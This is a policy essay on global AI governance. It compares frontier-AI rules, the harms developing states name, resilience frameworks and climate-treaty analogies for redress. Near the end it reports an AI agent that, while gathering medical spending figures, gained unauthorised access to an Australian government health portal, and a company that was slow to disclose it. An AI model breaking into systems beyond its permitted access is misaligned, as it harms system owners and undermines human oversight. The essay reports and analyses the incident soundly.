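The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice names four such risks: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other parts of the Act cover more familiar harms from AI used in hiring, credit and public benefits. In 2026 the EU postponed most of those rules by 16 months but left the duties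 on the most capable models in place, so for now the rules in force focus more on catastrophic risks than lawmakers intended.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they will manage catastrophic risk and report critical incidents. Its threshold for catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Voice-cloning fraud would fall far below that unless a single incident were enormous. But if the law prevents a catastrophe, people in Solomon Islands benefit as much as Californians.

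The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the main treaty with legal duties. States that ratify it must provide effective remedies, through their own legal systems, when the use of AI violates human rights. Countries outside Europe can join, but so far few developing countries have shown interest.

Leaders of the main AI powers have made different promises. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Days later, the Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards.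 All of these measures concern prevention, and no country without frontier AI developers took part in them.

The other initiatives of summer 2026 had little to do with catastrophe. Tanner and colleagues describe two that compete for members:

- The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's project. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish it, few of them African and none Western. China presents it as a way to help others build their own AI industries.
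- Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, with 24 signatories. Its first funding round offers between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects, beginning with a system to speed shipments through Panama.

The G7 leaders, meeting at Évian in June, made their most specific AI commitments on protecting children.

### The harms that developing states name

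When developing states speak as a group, they complain more often of missing out on AI than of being hurt by it. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on building AI capacity. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, a research organisation that belongs to developing countries, called for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". Both are demands for access to AI. A country without data centres may lose out economically, but that loss is not an injury it could ask another state to repair. The nearest equivalent in the climate talks is the demand for clean technology, which is separate from claims for adaptation or for loss and damage.

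Their statements also name about five kinds of harm, which differ in how well the evidence supports them and in what a remedy would look like.

**Job loss.** The Indian government's Economic Survey for 2024–25, which gave a chapter to AI and work, warned that India was especially vulnerable because so many of its technology workers provide routine services that AI could automate. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) also counts job losses among the risks. The UN panel cites one finding of a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and another, from Denmark, of almost no effect. It also notes that research on AI's economic effects focuses on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so little is known yet about the effects on a call centre in Manila or a translator in Dakar. Even if the losses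 prove large, a worker whose employer switches to a cheaper technology has not usually suffered a legal wrong.

**Poor performance in local languages.** In the same strategy, African governments worry that systems trained on other people's data will misrepresent their societies and crowd out local languages and knowledge. Some of this is a demand for access, since a Hausa speaker who gets clumsier answers than an English speaker benefits less. But the panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data. If a chatbot warns about a dangerous drug combination in English but fails to do so in Hausa, a Hausa speaker may be injured.

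**Fraud and disinformation.** The Association of Southeast Asian Nations' 2024 guide to AI governance lists deepfakes, impersonation, fraud and disinformation among the risks of generative AI. The African Union's strategy also covers disinformation. The UN panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language, to which safeguards designed elsewhere may be poorly suited. These cases have an identifiable victim and often a measurable loss, so of the five they come closest to a claim for redress. But the fraudster is usually the first to blame, and may be impossible to find.

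**Exploitative data work.** Workers in Kenya and elsewhere label data and screen violent material for foreign technology companies, often for very low pay. Complaints about this work come mainly from the workers, their lawyers and their unions. Governments have conflicting interests because they want the jobs. In December 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, told outsourcing companies that the government had changed the law so that nobody could take them to court again. A regime that hears only from states might miss this harm.

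**Dependence.** At Havana in 2023, the G77 and China rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back developing countries. The declaration covered technology in general, but the worry applies strongly to AI. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The panel also mentions the "coercive power" of withdrawing computing support. Richer countries share the concern. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Dependence is a vulnerability rather than a completed harm, and the response would be to build resilience, for example by keeping a copy of a model that the supplier cannot switch off.

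Among developing states, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm, and India, Kenya and Nigeria also joined the Seoul statement on weapons and human oversight. But when developing states draft their own texts, they give more space to harms that are already occurring.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) gives the most developed account of what resilience could involve. It observes that most AI policy tries to control which systems companies develop and who can access them. This becomes harder over time because the cost of reaching any given capability falls and more developers can afford it. Restrictions also block useful applications as well as harmful ones. The paper therefore proposes to complement these controls by taking a capability and its spread as given and reducing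 the harm that follows.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Limits on development and release act on the first two stages. At the later stages, society can *avoid* the dangerous use by making it less likely, *defend* against it by stopping an attempt from causing harm, or *remedy* the harm by limiting the damage that follows.

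Suppose a gang clones voices to trick people into sending mobile money. It makes 10,000 calls, 5% of them work, and each victim loses $200, for a total loss of $100,000. If the threat of prosecution cuts the number of calls to 7,000 (avoidance), the loss falls to $70,000. If the payment company then delays large transfers to unfamiliar numbers (defence), and only 2% of calls work, the loss falls to $28,000. If the company can also freeze the gang's accounts and return 40% of the money, the loss falls to $16,800. No single measure comes close to stopping the fraud, but together they prevent or recover about five-sixths of the loss. None of them requires the country to have influence over the company that built the voice-cloning model.

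Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. Two of these could be catastrophic, so resilience applies to severe harms as well as lesser ones. How useful each stage is depends on the harm. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but after an extreme loss of control there may be nobody able to remedy the harm, in which case protection depends almost entirely on prevention and the earlier stages.

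The framework's "remedy" is also broader than redress. A hospital that restores its records from a backup after a cyberattack has remedied part of the harm, but nobody has compensated it. The framework covers what a society could do but not who should pay for it, the question that divided the parties to the climate talks for thirty years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired and more than 100 experts wrote, devotes a section to resilience. It argues that safeguards on AI systems will sometimes fail, so societies need to be able to absorb the shock and recover. Its examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still cannot buy the materials. It cautions that there is little evidence so far on how well many such measures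 work.

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that a new capability usually appears first in a few expensive systems and becomes cheap and widespread later. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare. For example, a hospital can patch its software before tools that find the flaws are widely available to criminals. The buffer helps a country less if it doesn't know what is coming. The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so early warnings and test results could be among the cheapest forms of resilience aid. They would be politically easier to give than money, although developers might object to sharing details of dangerous capabilities widely.

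### Where the commitments and money go

Sorting existing promises by purpose shows how little the three categories have in common with what governments actually fund.

| Purpose | Main commitments | Force | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | EU and Californian rules for frontier developers; company promises at Seoul; US–China dialogue; White House accord | The EU and Californian rules bind companies; the rest are voluntary or political | Companies' own spending and national safety institutes |
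| Resilience | US plan for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse; national research grants | Voluntary for companies | Small public grants; a larger private pledge from OpenAI's foundation |
| Redress | Remedies under the Council of Europe convention; a general encouragement at Seoul | Binding only on states that ratify the convention | No international fund |
| Access, outside the three categories | New Delhi charter on sharing AI resources; UN capacity-building; China's proposed organisation | Voluntary or political | $400 million for Current AI; a proposed UN fund of $3 billion |

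Current AI, a partnership launched in Paris with $400 million, supports public-interest AI and open data. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. This money is mainly for access to AI, though a better data set in a local language could also make a system safer to use. Fortune put the boost to commercial investment from the New Delhi summit at $200 billion, but investors will expect to earn that money back, and much of it will go to data centres in India.

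Resilience funding is smaller and harder to trace. Britain announced an £8.5 million grant programme in 2024 for research on protecting society from AI risks. In 2025 OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money between them. The US clearinghouse is meant to coordinate voluntary efforts to find and fix software flaws in critical infrastructure. Developed countries promised poorer countries money for adaptation in Article 4.4 of the climate convention, but no government has promised them regular money to withstand AI harm.

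The international agenda offers even less for redress. A fraud victim in Nairobi may be able to sue or complain to a regulator, but no international body will compensate her, and no government has committed to creating one.

### How far the premise holds

Frontier catastrophe was central to the Bletchley agenda and the safety part of the Seoul statement, but marginal in Paris and almost absent in New Delhi. At the UN, the scientific panel treats it as one serious danger among many, while the Global Digital Compact and the Geneva dialogue give more emphasis to development, access and rights. The focus on frontier catastrophe is clearer outside these forums, in Californian law, in the EU's rules for the most capable models and, judging by their announced terms, in the US–China dialogue and the White House accord.

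A state with no AI industry therefore has a seat in the forums where governments discuss access to AI and promise little, but not in those where legislators and frontier powers decide what developers must do. Vulnerable states could make their climate claims under the 1992 Convention, but there is no equivalent treaty on frontier AI under which they could make a claim for resilience or redress.

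## Whether a wider agenda helps or hinders the prevention of catastrophe

No treaty on frontier AI exists yet, so governments can still choose what one would cover. A narrow treaty would deal only with preventing catastrophe, while a wide one would also help states build resilience and offer them redress for harm. Supporters of each can argue that their version would make a catastrophe less likely, and cite evidence from the climate talks.

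### The argument from exclusion

A government that gets nothing visible from a treaty has little reason to enforce it. Suppose Kenya agrees to inspect data centres and prosecute people who strip safeguards from AI models. It would have to train inspectors and pay them every year to reduce a danger that most voters may never notice. If the same treaty helped Kenyan banks stop voice-cloning fraud, ministers would have a benefit to show at home. Stopping this fraud also requires much of the same expertise as enforcing the safeguards.

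In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenge the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter to the prevention of an AI catastrophe. Three of their four claims concern how companies build AI. Companies might train powerful systems in developing countries, they use workers there to rate models' answers, and some release models that local developers can modify. The fourth is that developing states have often changed international rules by adopting a shared account of what the problem is and who should solve it.

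Abungu and colleagues' climate example is the belief that a low-carbon transition would hold back economic growth. This belief was persuasive because other countries had grown rich on fossil fuels and the poorest had done least to cause the warming. At Paris in 2015, India, the world's third-largest emitter and heavily dependent on coal, argued that developing countries should have room to grow within the remaining carbon budget. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries should take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets. Abungu and colleagues have no doubt that pressure from India and its supporters made a big difference to this outcome.

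It is hard to tell how much of that was due to the narrative. The Convention had divided responsibility between rich and poor countries since 1992, and other states also wanted India to restrain its emissions. The paper's second example, on medicines, is stronger. A 1994 trade agreement required all World Trade Organization members to protect patents, including drug patents, for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa and other developing states argued that public health mattered more. In 2001 the members confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and in 2003 they let countries without drug factories import the copies. The original agreement had neglected a major concern of its poorer members, and they reopened the question within seven years.

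Abungu and colleagues worry that governments that believe highly capable AI systems are essential for development might support weaker international rules, or relax their data and labour laws to attract developers. The paper warns that these states will become deeply suspicious if they have to fight for a voice, and may not support what others propose. It recommends including them from the start and making sure their officials understand the dangers, for example through training conferences.

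This is a case for wider membership, not for a wider agenda. The paper concentrates on catastrophe and sets aside most of the harm AI might do to people in developing countries. A government could accept the invitation, attend the training and still ask what the treaty would do for its own people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* illustrates the resentment a narrow agenda could cause. It questions whether existential risk should rank first, asks whose livelihoods that fear is about, and points to the misinformation Kenya has already suffered.

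A wider agenda would address that complaint but might not satisfy governments that mainly want growth. Developing states have so far asked more often for access to AI than for protection from it. A compensation fund would do little to persuade a minister who thinks limits on frontier AI will stop a data centre from being built in the country.

### The argument for a short list of duties

The main reason to put catastrophe first is that a society may get only one chance to prevent it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which threaten roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which allow no recovery. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could learn from the failure and write better rules.

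The fact that a catastrophe can't be reversed makes preventing it more important, but doesn't show that covering other subjects hinders prevention. Even the researchers whom Grey and Segerie describe as giving priority to unlikely but extreme events also want to address current harms. The case for a narrow treaty therefore needs another reason, such as limited negotiating time. At Belém in 2025, according to IISD's *COP 30 Outcome*, technical work on the adaptation indicators became entangled with the political argument over adaptation finance, and the parties failed to produce a coherent result. Such a delay would matter more for AI, because the systems under discussion can change considerably within a year.

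A short list of duties is also easier to verify. Suppose a treaty only required companies to report every training run above a certain size and admit inspectors, and ten companies with 50 large data centres were capable of such runs. A few hundred inspectors could cover them. If the treaty also required fair hiring software, safe chatbots in every major language and refunds for fraud victims, these duties would apply to millions of users in almost 200 countries, and no international body could check them all. States would soon routinely break some part of the treaty, which could make a breach of the important part seem less serious.

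Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes a related choice between strict duties and broad participation. The Kyoto Protocol's binding targets probably discouraged the United States from joining. The Paris Agreement let each state choose its own target and attracted more than 190 parties, but it does not oblige them to meet those targets. For frontier AI, a weak treaty with 190 members would do less to prevent a catastrophe than a strict one between the United States and China.

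### A narrow treaty with a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a narrow target with money for developing states. It began with limits on eight chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mostly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Parties had to restrict trade in the chemicals with states that stayed out. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

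China and India did not join the treaty at first. They used few CFCs but expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators, so a treaty without them might have failed in the long run. In 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. If a refrigerator factory cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million with a substitute, the Fund would pay the $2 million difference. The parties gave it $160 million for the first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if more large users joined, with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

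Supporters of a wider AI agenda can fairly point out that narrow limits without money had failed to attract the two most important future users. But the Multilateral Fund paid only for compliance, not for helping people with skin cancer or protecting people from stronger sunlight. In the language of the climate talks, all its money went to mitigation, and each factory that changed its equipment also protected the donors. Even so, the United States opposed new money until shortly before the 1990 meeting, and the parties recorded that the Fund was "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues.

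The narrow target also made enforcement easier because CFC emissions can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. A short list of duties makes compliance easier to verify only if outsiders can detect a breach.

An AI fund on the Montreal model could pay India to inspect data centres, or Kenya to investigate people who modify models for criminal use. But it would offer very little to a country like Solomon Islands, because a state with no large data centres would have almost no compliance costs to claim, however much its people lost to fraud. The fund would therefore reward states for helping with prevention, which the most vulnerable states could be among the least able to do.

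### How linkage can help or block agreement

Issue linkage would go further than the Montreal Protocol by combining limits on frontier AI with money for something else. Suppose Norland, the fictional rich country introduced earlier, has frontier AI companies, while Maravia, also fictional, has none but hopes to attract foreign data centres. The first proposal limits frontier training and allows inspectors into both countries, so that Norland's companies cannot escape the rules by moving to Maravia. Under the second, Norland would pay for a resilience and redress fund. The figures are each government's estimates of what it would gain or lose, in billions of dollars a year, after counting money, safety and political trouble.

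| Proposal | Norland | Maravia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits alone | +6 | −2 | Maravia refuses |
| Fund alone | −3 | +5 | Norland refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | Both accept |

Each proposal fails separately, but the package leaves both governments better off.

If Norland's legislature begins to fear open-ended compensation claims, its government might count the fund as a loss of 8 instead of 3. The package would then be worth −2 to Norland, which would refuse it, and both proposals would fail. A smaller fund might save the agreement. If halving the fund also halves its value to each side, the package would be worth +2 to Norland and +0.5 to Maravia, and both would sign.

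In this version linkage wastes time but does not lose an agreement, because neither proposal could have passed alone. Linkage does more harm if Maravia also benefits from the limits. Suppose Maravia values them at +1 instead of −2, because a catastrophe would reach its people too, while the full fund still costs Norland 8. Both states would now accept the limits alone. But if Maravia refuses to sign without the fund, Norland will reject the package and both will lose an agreement they wanted. Maravia might risk this because it cannot be sure how much the fund would cost Norland. If Norland were bluffing, Maravia could get 6 instead of 1.

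Whether linking the limits to a fund is worth the risk depends partly on how states without frontier developers see the limits. If they expect to lose from them, they need something in return. If they mainly expect protection, the limits might pass without a fund, and linking the two puts the limits at risk.

### What linkage has achieved in the climate talks

Linking issues in the climate talks has done more to keep states inside an agreement than to cut emissions. The Paris compromise on loss and damage let both the small island states and the United States join. At COP27 the European Union offered a loss and damage fund in return for stronger commitments on emissions, but it got almost none of the commitments it wanted.

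At the Belém summit of 2025, as at COP27, the promise of money did not persuade the oil producers to accept stronger language on fossil fuels. *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment* (Bardsley, 2025) reports that the final agreement included the call to triple adaptation finance but left out the fossil fuel language that more than 80 countries had sought. Those countries settled for "roadmaps" that the Brazilian presidency would prepare outside the formal UN process, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belém*.

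COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, is a harder test because the parties failed to adopt the main text even though they rejected no particular part of it. A COP presidency often proposes a "cover decision", which Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* describes as a way to address political issues that other decisions have not properly covered. At Antalya, two such texts, together called the Antalya Pact, combined fossil fuels, carbon capture, electrification, trade measures and adaptation finance in one package. Under the consensus rule, any party that disliked one part could block all of it.

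The COP31 talks ran more than 44 hours past their scheduled close. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reported that this was the first summit since Copenhagen in 2009 to fail to adopt its cover decision. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted strong language on fossil fuels, while more than 130 countries wanted to repeat the 2023 promise to move away from them. The last draft mentioned the 2023 decision only indirectly and did not name coal, oil or gas. The EU, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize rejected it, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. Several of them also objected to the draft's emphasis on carbon capture, which they feared would be an excuse to keep drilling.

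Money was the other main dispute. Fakti's *COP31 Ends Without Agreement Due to Dispute Over Fossil Fuels* reported that European countries did not intend to add to their existing pledges. India, speaking for a group of developing countries that includes several large emitters, complained that developed countries would not engage on finance. It also wanted the text to name the countries whose past emissions had used up most of the carbon budget. Even so, India said its group was ready to go ahead.

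Meanwhile the parties adopted 46 decisions. Besides those on the Adaptation Fund and the adaptation indicators, they included a timetable for a new mechanism, due to begin operating in 2027, to support workers and communities during the move to clean energy, according to Daily Sabah. The parties also agreed how a work programme on climate finance would proceed in 2027 and 2028. The proposed target of raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035 failed along with the pact, but more than 90 countries had already backed a separate initiative on electrification, according to allAfrica.

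Supporters of a narrow AI treaty can cite this result as evidence that tying a subject to one that is harder to agree on can delay both. The adaptation roadmap was part of the pact and failed with it, although the objections that blocked the pact were mainly about fossil fuels. The roadmap might have passed as a separate decision.

But COP31 does not show that demands for adaptation money prevented an agreement on emissions. The states that rejected the pact wanted it to do more about emissions, and some of them, such as the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, also stood to gain a lot from adaptation finance. A summit confined to emissions would have faced the same dispute over fossil fuels. Nor did anyone at Antalya really offer the trade that makes linkage work. European states asked for stronger language on fossil fuels without offering new money, and the main opponents of that language were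 oil exporters, whom adaptation finance was unlikely to win over.

The 46 decisions are also weaker evidence for separate negotiations than they appear, because parties find it easiest to finish the items on which they already nearly agree. Negotiators at the preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2026 also worked through separate agenda items, but Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reported that they failed to agree on either faster emissions cuts or adaptation funding.

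### Whether one concern crowds out another

The preventionists of the 1990s feared that people who heard about adaptation would lose interest in cutting emissions. Psychologists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has a seat belt. But reading about sea walls may also make the danger seem more real, and so make people more interested in cutting emissions.

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested both ideas. In their first experiment, people read a news article that described an irrigation technology as a way to cope with drought, as a way to reduce emissions, or simply as more efficient. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology than those who read the other versions. A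 second experiment did not reproduce that gain. Neither experiment found evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

Later experiments mostly agree. *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other* reports five experiments in four countries, with 4,800 participants in total, that found no evidence that people treat adaptation and mitigation as substitutes and weak evidence of the opposite. In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) examined whether information about the cost of adaptation changes support for emissions cuts. They surveyed 2,000 people online, according to their article in The Conversation, *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Issue*, a list of research summaries for campaigners, describes the likely effect as a modest increase in support.

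Some evidence, though, suggests that a wider agenda can weaken support for prevention. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* interprets earlier research as showing that attention to adaptation, especially through green technology, makes university students less willing to reduce emissions. Its own three experiments, with 1,500 students in China, looked for ways to counter this effect. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that learning about carbon dioxide removal can reduce support for mitigation policies. People may react differently to a technology that seems able to undo the problem than to a sea wall that protects one town. If so, a technical fix for AI misuse that sounded complete would be more likely to weaken support for limits on AI than training hospital staff to keep working during a computer failure.

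*Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015) surveyed two European samples, of 616 and 309 people, and found that those willing to reduce emissions also tended to be willing to prepare for climate impacts. The samples were not representative, and a correlation cannot show what would happen if a government moved money between mitigation and adaptation.

Critics in the AI debate have mostly claimed that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, not the reverse. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and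 the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none.

People who read about existential risks became more inclined to think AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment they rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing them.

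The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

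The experiments were a mild test, since participants read a few headlines once and had no budget to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that the experiments did not examine funding, expertise or regulatory attention, which matter more to a treaty. A reader can worry about fraud and bioweapons at the same time, but a small foreign ministry with one AI specialist may have to choose between a meeting on fraud and one on bioweapons.

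Political tactics that do not depend on headlines can also distract people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) generally finds the distraction argument weak, but accepts that technology executives could divert attention from current harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

For an AI treaty, a more useful experiment would test whether promises of resilience and redress make people less willing to support limits on frontier AI. The closest evidence concerns public interest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. That would help a wide agenda attract support. However, the lead authors work for a foundation that wants to mobilise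 the public. Also, someone worried about a job may want retraining rather than inspections of frontier developers.

### What other states have to bargain with

Developing states could bargain over emissions because rich countries could not solve the problem without them. China alone produces nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. If every developed country stopped emitting, well over half of global emissions would remain. Small island states had no such leverage, but they negotiated in the same group as states that did.

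Frontier AI is different because the United States and China have nearly all the leading developers and most of the computing power. China is a partner of the developing states in the climate talks, but it is also a frontier power in AI. It could support their demands for access or aid, but it is less likely to support liability rules that might apply to its own companies. The United States and China could do much to prevent a catastrophe by agreeing on limits between themselves, but a coalition of other states could not easily force them to agree.

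A country that hosts the data centres where companies train frontier systems can require reports and inspections. Abungu and colleagues suggest that India could become such a host, noting in 2023 that it had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. But before it builds, a company can choose the country with the fewest conditions, so host states would do better to agree on common conditions first. Once a company has spent billions on a site it cannot move, the government can ask for more, though this may discourage the next investor. The United States also controls exports of the most advanced chips, so it can influence which countries become hosts.

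**Minerals.** The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt. After it suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, the price more than doubled. A mining state can therefore disrupt the market. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so carmakers would suffer more than AI companies, which can afford to pay more for small quantities. An embargo also wouldn't affect chips already in data centres. Richer places hold the strongest positions in the supply chain. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

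**Markets and workers.** India has more than 1.4 billion people, and AI companies want them as customers. A country with a large market can require safety tests, incident reports or refunds for fraud victims as a condition of sale. Such conditions work well against harms from products on sale, but much less well against catastrophes from frontier systems, because a developer could lose control of a system before selling it. Abungu and colleagues also propose that countries where workers rate models' answers should raise wages and taxes on that work, which would make advanced training more expensive. They concede that the leading companies might simply pay. Developers have also relied more on automated feedback since 2023, which weakens this form of pressure.

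**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and alter it. The best of these models are months behind the most advanced ones. Abungu and colleagues give the early example of Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers made in 2023 by training a smaller model on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Another AI model rated its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. More careful tests found that such imitations copied style better than ability, but Abungu and colleagues also describe later methods that narrowed the gap. India and Singapore already had developers with the skill to do this work.

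Open-weight models make other states more important as time passes. If a frontier system becomes able to help design a dangerous virus in January, and an open-weight model can do the same by October, a few companies and two governments could contain the danger for nine months. After that, prevention would also depend on police, laboratories and sellers of synthetic DNA in every country where someone might download the model. The frontier powers could try to avoid this by restricting the release of weights, since most leading open-weight developers are in the United States or China. But that would take away the form of access many developing countries find most affordable.

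States outside the frontier therefore have much more to offer against misuse than against loss of control inside a frontier company, which affects what they can reasonably expect in return. Money that helps Kenya find people misusing open-weight models would also protect Americans and Chinese, much as a new refrigerator factory in India protected the ozone layer over Europe. Compensating a Kenyan who has already lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam would not protect the frontier powers, so her government would have to give them another reason to pay.

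## How redress for cross-border AI harm could work

Suppose a Kenyan loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam, or a foreign company's AI agent breaks into a government server in Australia. Before the victim can be paid, someone has to establish that harm occurred, trace it to a particular system, decide who pays, set the size of the compensation pool, and choose what triggers payment. States have argued over most of these questions in the climate talks since 1991. A few other fields, such as nuclear power, already have working answers to them.

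### What AI could borrow from existing schemes

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares several ways of sharing the cost of harm across borders. It deals with harm to third parties, meaning people who neither built nor deployed the system that hurt them. Tran argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation, particularly where the developer, user and victim are in different countries.

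Tran sorts risks by complexity and response time, using a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly. Complexity is low when it is easy to identify the victims and measure their losses. Response time is how long it takes to respond, repair the damage and compensate people.

| Complexity and response time | Example outside AI | Existing arrangement | Difficulty in copying it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
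| Low, short | Vaccine injury | International no-fault compensation during COVID-19 | Public money might cover risks that companies take for profit |
| Low, long | Reactor accident | Layers of private, national and international cover | Many companies share responsibility for an AI system, and some are small |
| High, short | Financial crisis | Coordinated rescue through the International Monetary Fund | States may prefer to act alone when their security is at stake |
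| High, long | Environmental damage | Climate agreements | Harm is diffuse, so those who should pay can delay |

The vaccine scheme is the closest to what an individual AI victim would need. During the pandemic, international agencies compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. The scheme also reached places with weak courts and reduced manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits worldwide. Tran doubts that governments should finance a similar scheme for AI, because vaccination clearly benefits the public, while AI companies work mainly for profit. Funding the scheme through a levy on those companies would meet much of that objection.

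Tran does not propose a single design, partly because one AI model can cause harms that belong in different rows of the table. A general-purpose model could give a patient bad advice, help bring down a payment network, and spread a bias through government offices for years. It is also hard to determine who is responsible. In one of Tran's examples, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The firm may be too small to pay for the injuries the chatbot causes, and the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. Rivalry between the United States and China also makes a binding agreement on liability unlikely.

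The paper recommends a mixture of strict liability, pooled funds and shared international cover. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle which of them should deal with which harm, which depends on where a claim is most likely to fail.

### Establishing harm and tracing it to a system

Victims of AI harm may not know that anything has happened, whereas people who lose a house to the sea know they have lost it but have difficulty proving why. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to find figures on Australia's medical spending, and the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the dates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), OpenAI discovered this 54 days later and took another 30 days to tell the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare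 breach* (2026) reports that the company's email then went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

Australia had not detected the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why. Climate claimants can use public weather records and satellite images, but in this case OpenAI held the main evidence. A redress scheme for AI would therefore need rules requiring companies to report incidents and keep records before it needed a fund. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

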